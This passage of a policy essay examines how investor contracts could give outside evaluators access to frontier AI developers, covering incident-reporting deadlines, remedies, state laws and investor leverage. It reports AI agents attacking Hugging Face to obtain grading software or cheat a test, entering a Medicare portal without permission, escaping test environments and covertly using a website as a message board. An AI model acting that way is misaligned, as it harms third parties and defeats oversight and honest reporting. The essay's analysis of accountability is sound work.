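If a contract required only "an independent evaluation", a developer could choose an evaluator that needs its approval to publish, and so keep the results to itself. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier. METR is in the highest tier and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public.

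A developer can redact much of the evidence even when the evaluator is free to publish its conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment began before Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

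Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from the public, but it is weaker as a reason to withhold it from everyone. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently.

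The draft lets the developer's board see everything. It could also let an outside expert, bound to secrecy, check whether each redaction was justified. That would delay every report by days and add another person who might leak it.

The investor gets only a page because the largest investors also sell competing models. Congress may make sharing somewhat easier. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control and about cyber or biological threats. OpenAI's policy chief said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need such an exemption. A partner that wanted full test reports could still face objections, because the proposal covers information about threats and a full report would also reveal what the model does well.

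The 14-day deadline for the board's answer is a compromise. If directors had two days, they might sign whatever managers had drafted. If they had three months, the developer would lose a lot of money even when the evaluator had found nothing wrong, and would press the evaluator to skip the test. The evaluator needs a deadline too, since otherwise it could block a release by not finishing.

### When does the 72-hour clock start?

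A duty to report incidents matters most when the developer would rather keep them quiet. The 72-hour reporting period could start when an incident happens or when the developer discovers it. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much this choice matters.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced the incident the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

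In the other case, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The dates are less well documented than those of the July attack, so we assume that an agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, that OpenAI learned of it sometime in August, and that it told the Australian government on 10 September. The table treats the day OpenAI first told outsiders as the day it would have told its investor.

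| Incident | Clock starts | Notice due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | When the attack begins, 11 July | 14 July | A week late |
| Hugging Face | At discovery, 20 July | 23 July | Two days early |
| Medicare portal | At the access, 18 June | 21 June | 81 days late |
| Medicare portal | At discovery, in August | Between 4 August and 3 September | At least a week late |

If the deadline runs from the event, OpenAI misses it in both cases before it knows anything has happened. A developer would be unlikely to accept that term, and penalizing it for not reporting what it didn't know wouldn't make it report any sooner. If the deadline runs from discovery, OpenAI meets it for Hugging Face and misses it for Medicare, which seems fairer. But a developer could then avoid the duty by not looking closely at what its agents were doing.

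New York's new transparency law deals with part of this problem. Its *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the 72-hour clock when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so managers can't delay the clock by putting off a formal conclusion.

This wording could have made a large difference in July. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. If the contract had counted an escape from a test environment as an incident, and if the staff had reason to suspect one that day, OpenAI would have had to notify its investor by 30 June. An investor or evaluator might then have asked why the test was still running.

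The Medicare case needs a different fix, because OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for weeks. The contract could require the developer to review its agents' activity at least monthly. If a review had found the access by 18 July, notice would have been due by 21 July, 51 days before OpenAI told the Australian government. The reviews would take staff time and computing, and they might still miss an agent that concealed its activity.

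A partner also needs a way to check that the developer is honest about what it finds. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had used a German website as a message board from May, and that the company seemed to know and never disclosed it. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo, said that outsiders were "just relying on the AI developers" to investigate such incidents and report them honestly. An evaluator with access to the monitoring records could compare them with the developer's notices.

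The contract must also define "incident." OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. If each one required a notice within 72 hours, the investor might stop reading the notices carefully. The contract could require 72-hour notice only when a model enters a system without permission or disables monitoring, and a monthly list of other incidents.

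The short deadline should apply even if nobody outside the company is harmed. OpenAI's agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and several researchers told NPR that this worried them more than the intrusion into Hugging Face.

Seventy-two hours is enough only for a short first notice. New York's official reporting form will cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers can file a correction later, and a contract should allow the same, because early accounts are often wrong. For example, OpenAI first indicated that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Outside investigators later found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of the agents involved were trying to get the source code of the software that graded them.

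### What should follow a breach?

A late safety notice may cost an investor nothing, so damages would achieve little. The July attack harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI's investors would have struggled to show what they lost because it went undiscovered for nine days. The contract could set a fixed sum in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment. If the sum is modest, a developer might also choose to pay it and break its promise. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $3 billion, so a developer would save money by paying $100 million to skip a test.

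Withholding a tranche doesn't require a lawsuit. Suppose an investor holds back $5 billion for each day that a notice is overdue, and the developer borrows the money at 8.5% in the meantime:

$5 billion × 8.5% ÷ 365 = about $1.2 million a day

For the Medicare notice, which was at least a week overdue, that comes to a little over $8 million. A rich developer would hardly notice the loss, although the embarrassment might trouble it more. The remedy works better when the developer refuses a test, because the investor withholds the money until the test is done and the cost keeps growing. It stops working once the investor has paid the last tranche.

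A court order works best for documents, such as a finished report that the developer won't pass to its board. An order to give an evaluator "adequate access" is much harder to supervise, since the judge would have to settle disputes about passwords, interviews and unfinished models. The more precisely a contract lists what the evaluator may see, the more easily a court can enforce it. The parties can also agree in advance that damages would be inadequate, which should make an order easier to get, though it might still come too late if the launch is only a week away.

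Even California, which can seek civil penalties, also wants injunctions against OpenAI. Its attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had misled the public and created a public nuisance. Besides the injunctions, he asked for penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would mean little to OpenAI, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

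The draft so far binds only the developer. If a partner breaks the rules, the remedy is to suspend its licence. When Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint Deployment Safety Board, a contract could have suspended its right to use the model until the review was finished. That would have stopped the unsafe conduct, which a fine or a withheld payment can't do. A developer would still hesitate to suspend a partner that supplied its computers. Suspension would also hurt any hospitals or banks that had already bought the model from the partner, so it works best before customers depend on the model.

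### What do laws and voluntary promises already supply?

A contract doesn't have to create all these duties from nothing, because three American states have passed laws that cover some of them.

| State | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Required outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
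| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains California's deadlines, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives Illinois's. With a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours, OpenAI would have been on time in the Medicare case only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

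The deadlines apply only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's summary also mentions major property damage and models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. On the narrower reading, an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify as a loss of control, because nobody was physically hurt. New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its shorter deadline may not apply to such an attack either. A contract could copy New York's deadline and reporting form but define an incident more broadly.

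The states also keep most of what they receive confidential. California's law requires developers to send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York will collect similar summaries and exempts both these and its incident reports from public records requests. An investor therefore sees these filings only if the developer or the state shares them. A contract could entitle the investor, or its evaluator, to a copy of each incident report on the day the developer files it. New York already uses this method. If it accepts a federal standard in place of its own, developers must send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them.

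Private parties can't enforce the New York law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the investor in the example above withheld its $5 billion, each day of delay would cost the developer more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. A contract that only repeated the legal duties would therefore still add a second enforcer with its own remedy.

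Illinois law comes closest to the evaluation part of the draft. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An investor could ask for the audit report. But a compliance audit checks whether a developer followed the rules, including its own published framework, which could be weak. An annual audit could also miss a model trained and released between audits. The contract would still need to require a test of each new model.

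The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A contract could instead set a reporting deadline in hours.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more access than the state laws require. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would follow. METR's team had started at Anthropic by mid-October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and it linked the agreements to its commitments under September's voluntary White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

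Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that they have less access than Altman pledged, which was access comparable to an employee's. His criticism is fair for Apollo, whose researchers can talk only to approved staff about agreed questions. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the two must still agree on METR's access.

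Even the stronger arrangement at Anthropic can change. The company negotiated the terms with its evaluators. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both developers were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It has since given METR much more freedom, but no investor is known to have a right to preserve that freedom.

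An investor could easily add that right by incorporating the existing arrangement by reference. Anthropic might promise to keep at least one evaluator with the access METR has now, and to replace it within 60 days if the relationship ends. The clause should attach the current terms so that Anthropic couldn't weaken them and still meet its promise. It could also incorporate the state laws as worded on the day of signing, along with any stricter later version. This is the easiest version of the clause to obtain, because Anthropic would be committing to very little that it hasn't already promised in public.

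### What changes after a stock market listing?

A private company can show an investor almost anything if the investor agrees to keep it secret. Investors' rights to private reports often end when the company lists its shares and starts publishing its accounts. An investor that negotiates a safety right before a listing should therefore make sure the contract preserves that right afterwards.

A listing also subjects a company to Regulation FD, a US securities rule that broadly prevents it from giving important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless it also informs the public. The rule exempts disclosures to recipients that have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. Amazon could receive a statement about an unreleased Claude model under that exception, but it might then be unable to trade its Anthropic shares until the information was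 public.

A contract could avoid this problem by requiring Anthropic to publish the one-page statement when the investor receives it, perhaps on the day of the model's release. The investor would get no private warning, but it could still sue if the statement never appeared. A more urgent warning could go to the evaluator and the board, neither of which needs to be free to trade.

OpenAI's investors have more time to negotiate, because Altman has said that its listing will not take place until 2027.

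## Why does a minority investor's leverage run out?

An investor needs bargaining power both to obtain a strong safety clause and to enforce it later, and that power usually shrinks as the developer grows. By the end of 2026, Anthropic could replace almost any investor's money, while its largest investors stood to lose billions of dollars from a public dispute with it.

### What each side loses by walking away

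Suppose Amazon told Anthropic that it would withhold a $5 billion tranche until an outside evaluator had tested the next Claude model. The tranche would equal 3.8% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held on 30 June 2026. The November listing then raised about $81 billion more, though some of this may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic planned for them to sell shares too. If Anthropic had received all of it, the tranche would equal 2.3% of the combined total.

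Anthropic could also raise the $5 billion from someone else. If it had to sell new shares at 2% below the market price, replacing Amazon's money would cost it about $100 million. Amazon's claim on Anthropic was worth $386 billion in December, so if news of the dispute lowered the share price by 2%, Amazon would lose $7.7 billion. Anthropic's managers could make the same calculation, and they would probably doubt that Amazon would carry out a threat to withhold the money.

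The founders would also lose money if the share price fell. But they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so the loss might worry them less than it would worry other shareholders.

Chips are harder to replace than money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter. The company told investors that this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named the short-term computing as one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

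If "significantly more" means 50% more, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in three months. Replacing $5 billion of chips at short notice would then cost more than 15 times as much as replacing $5 billion of cash. A partner that supplies chips can therefore make a much stronger threat than one that only invests, although its supply contract usually stops it from carrying it out.

A lender can also apply pressure without ending the deal. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic almost $1.7 billion more a year.

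A lender could use the same method for safety by charging a higher interest rate until an evaluator has finished its work. The higher rate would be easier to enforce than a threat to withdraw, because the lender would earn more by enforcing it. But Anthropic would have to accept the term, and it has other ways to borrow.

### When a developer has one main backer

An early-stage developer has much less choice. Take a company with $200 million in the bank that spends $50 million a month, and whose main backer has promised another $500 million. Without that money, it would run out of cash in four months, and finding a new backer might take six. Other investors would also wonder why the backer that knew the company best had pulled out. If the backer asked for a safety test that cost $20 million and delayed a launch by a month, the developer would almost certainly agree.

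The backer takes a risk too. If it owns 30% of a company valued at $2 billion, its $600 million stake could become worthless if the company runs out of money, and a founder who expects the backer to give in may refuse the test. The backer can avoid this problem by asking for the test before it first invests, when it has no stake to lose.

Anthropic was closer to this position in 2023. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on its listing, puts its value that September at about $4 billion. The following spring, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. Either investor would have had a better chance of getting a safety right then than now, although each knew that the other could replace at least some of its money.

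An investor's leverage is greatest when the developer's models are least capable. To use it, the investor has to write a clause years before anyone knows what dangerous models will look like. If the investor waits until the danger is obvious, the developer may no longer need its money.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is the best-known test of what a partner without a board seat can do. Microsoft had no director on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Neither Microsoft nor the other investors had the formal power to reverse the decision, yet Altman returned within days.

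OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion at the time, and the dismissal put much of that at risk. TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, EIN Presswire's summary of a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter.

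Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing, so it could have slowed OpenAI's work by withholding chips, and the directors would have known this without a threat. But withholding chips would have damaged Microsoft's own products, which ran on OpenAI's models. The chips may have mattered more because they made Microsoft a realistic place for OpenAI's researchers to go. They would have had computers to work on there, and Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

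Microsoft's promise to hire anyone who wanted to come gave the staff a way to leave together. Without it, many researchers could still have found jobs at other AI companies, but they would have scattered. The board might then have hoped that most would stay.

The employees were the one resource the board could not replace. More than 90% of them threatened to leave. If they had gone, the company would have had 70 people left, and the board would have had little to control. The employees' motives are harder to establish. Many held equity that would have lost most of its value if OpenAI had collapsed, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board had barely explained itself.

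The other investors probably mattered least, because they could refuse to fund OpenAI in future but couldn't offer 700 jobs or the chips to go with them. Everything happened within four days, so nobody can measure each effect separately. Most likely, the staff's threat forced the board to give way, and Microsoft's offer made that threat believable.

Suppose Microsoft had wanted the opposite, a delay to a profitable model that Altman was determined to release. Job offers would have been useless, because staff don't need a new employer to slow down. Staff with equity and the venture capitalists would mostly have opposed the delay. Microsoft's only remaining leverage would have been its chips, and withholding them would have hurt its own business as well as OpenAI's.

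The crisis may not have been about safety. The independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, though Stokel-Walker notes that the exact causes remain disputed. The crisis is therefore good evidence of how partners can protect their investment, but weak evidence of what they would do if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

Over that Thanksgiving weekend, TIME reported, Anthropic's investors and customers frantically asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

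Anthropic told TheWrap that the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus still gives the Trust no direct power to do so. But the Trust now chooses most of the directors, who could do so.

### Which way do investors push?

Investors sometimes push for caution. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. The activists were right that the issue could cost the company a great deal of money, but they couldn't make its managers act on it. Anthropic's founders are similarly protected from shareholders.

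Anthropic seems to expect pressure in the other direction. It was preparing to give its founders extra votes, partly to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to a report by The Information cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning have weaker grounds to complain when the company does so.

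Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 could have shown what its investors wanted. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards or lose a $200 million contract, according to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai. The government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. In August a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

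The contract was small, equal to about 4% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, but investors had reason to worry about the label. A long fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also awkward for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had funded Anthropic and all sell cloud services to the US military.

A limited search found no reliable record of an investor pressing Anthropic to give way or to hold firm. This is only weak evidence that investors stayed out of the dispute, because they could easily have called Anthropic's managers privately. Weinberg wrote in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* that Amodei's leadership style "frustrates some investors", which suggests at least some disagreement.

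The search also found no investor that publicly demanded safety information from OpenAI or Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it. Large investors may have asked questions privately. If they did, the public can't tell whether they asked how dangerous the agents were or how much the lawsuits would cost.

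### Can shareholders still override Anthropic's trust?

In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over Anthropic's board without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains how this worked (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023).

The trustees could agree to a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most directors, with the board. Shareholders could also make a change without the trustees if a supermajority, a share of the vote well above half, supported it. The lawyers called this third route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time, since the company would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

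Shareholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough could also sue to hold the Trust to its purpose. An investor worried about safety might have used this right against trustees who were neglecting their job, but it would have had to show that they had broken the terms of the Trust, which is much harder than showing that they had been too relaxed about a new model.

The lawyers gave no percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that publishing the percentages would do Anthropic little harm unless they made the Trust look weak. Critics also worried that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach the threshold.

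Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold for removing the Trust at 75% of the voting power until November 2025. It also describes an alternative route through majorities of the founders and of certain investors. Longterm Wiki is an automated database, and it rates this entry as only partly confirmed. According to the entry, non-voting preferred shares did not count towards the 75%. If that is right, Amazon and Google couldn't have used their non-voting shares to remove the Trust, however many they owned.

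Some kind of override seems to have survived the listing, but on thezvi's reading, the power to use it has moved to the founders and employees together. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Rijo reported that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. Anthropic's staff would therefore lose this vote if they left for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

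The exact thresholds are unclear. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the Trust's special share has its own conditions for amendment, and Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Outside shareholders might still have a separate route, but if the override counts ordinary votes, they can't reach a supermajority without the founders, who hold 50.1%.

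If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' special share without paying for it. The employees' special shares expire at the same time, but the Trust will keep choosing most of the directors if its own share still exists.

Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share to disappear. The prospectus says such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose and balance it against shareholders' returns, but trustees could no longer replace them.

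This kind of override does little for an investor that wants more caution. Shareholders can use it to remove the people who might stop a release, but not to order a safety test or delay a model themselves.

### Can mission guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter defend the override. They use "mission guardians" to mean people who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes and whom investors can't easily remove. Critics usually say such guardians do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, since they answer to nobody and don't bear the consequences of a bad decision.

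Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion.

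Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). That range probably overstates the boycott's damage, because Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after it tried to buy GSK's consumer-health business.

In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business, after which the directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

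Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman and nearly wiped out the investors, then lost its most safety-minded members. Several leading researchers later left to found competitors. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it.

The OpenAI example is weaker than the one about ice cream. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", but the independent review did not find that safety was a reason. If the directors acted only because they no longer trusted their chief executive, they weren't sacrificing profits for the mission. It is also hard to know whether the researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing.

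Fried thinks Anthropic's supermajority override, or "kill switch", makes its trustees more careful. He expects them to back off if investors strongly object, so they can nudge the company but "can't go too far", though he acknowledges that nobody has tested this. His account fitted Anthropic in June 2026, when investors could use the override, but it fits less well now that the founders and employees seem to control the override.

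His argument also implies that trustees who back off whenever investors strongly object will be least effective when a dangerous model is very profitable, because investors will object most then. The two examples could equally support giving guardians more power. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever could overrule them, and OpenAI's board failed because its staff could move to another employer.

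People who expect investors to weaken safety commitments can point to Anthropic's history. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that employees repeatedly told one critic the policy bound Anthropic to a mast, like Ulysses resisting the sirens. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

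Competition explains that change at least as well as investor pressure does, but the two are hard to separate because investors are paying for a company that keeps up with its rivals.

The worry about investors may soon face a new test. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. The worry will look weaker if Anthropic follows those rules even though they visibly hurt its business, and stronger if it rewrites the definition before they apply.

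Investors can also weaken safeguards by paying less for the shares. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Suppose buyers demanded a 10% discount because a safety committee could halt releases. To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell shares that would otherwise be worth $66.7 billion. Existing owners would bear the $6.7 billion difference, which would give them a reason to want the committee's power reduced.

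### Why investors seldom push together

An investor that obtains a safety right early may still lose it as the company grows. An investor that owns 10% of a developer and buys no more shares will own about 5.1% after three funding rounds if each round's new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged company. If its right to see test results lasts only while it owns at least 6%, the third round ends that right. The investor could ask for a right that lasts as long as it holds any shares, but later investors may want the company to remove earlier investors' privileges before they invest.

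Other investors can also waive a minority investor's right. Investors often share one agreement with the company, and such agreements commonly let the holders of a majority of the covered shares waive a right for everyone. An investor that cares about safety is better off with a separate contract that only it can waive.

Each investor has little reason to enforce such rights itself. If one demands a safety test, all of them benefit from a safer company, but only that one risks losing its place in the next funding round. Each may therefore wait for another to complain. They could make the demand together, but an agreement among Amazon, Google and Microsoft would worry competition authorities, and the three don't necessarily want the same things.

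An investor's other contracts with the developer can also work against safety. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although the published contract does not show the amounts. Broadcom takes notes in place of rent, so it depends on Anthropic's future income for repayment, and a long delay to a model would make that loan riskier. Both companies have reason to want Anthropic to sell more, and they can tell it so without a board seat.

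The largest obstacle is probably the money the investor would lose by slowing a release. If a three-month delay lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon's claim would fall by about $3.9 billion. Amazon would also lose resale fees, but these are much smaller. If the delayed model would have brought in $3 billion, with a sixth of those sales going through Amazon's cloud, a fee of 16 cents per dollar would come to only $80 million.

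Amazon could still want the delay if it thought the model was dangerous enough. If a serious accident would halve Anthropic's value, it would cost Amazon:

$386 billion × ½ = $193 billion

The delay would then be worth its cost to Amazon if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than about two percentage points. An investor that thinks the risk is lower than that would rather launch, even if it would pay for a test that caused no delay.

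This calculation leaves out harm to people who own no Anthropic shares. If Claude helped someone attack a hospital, Amazon would count the lawsuits and the fall in the share price, but not most of the patients' losses. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would count somewhat more of the damage, because an attack that shut down banks or power grids would hurt its other holdings. It might accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk than Amazon would, but it would usually own too little of any one developer to negotiate a private contract.
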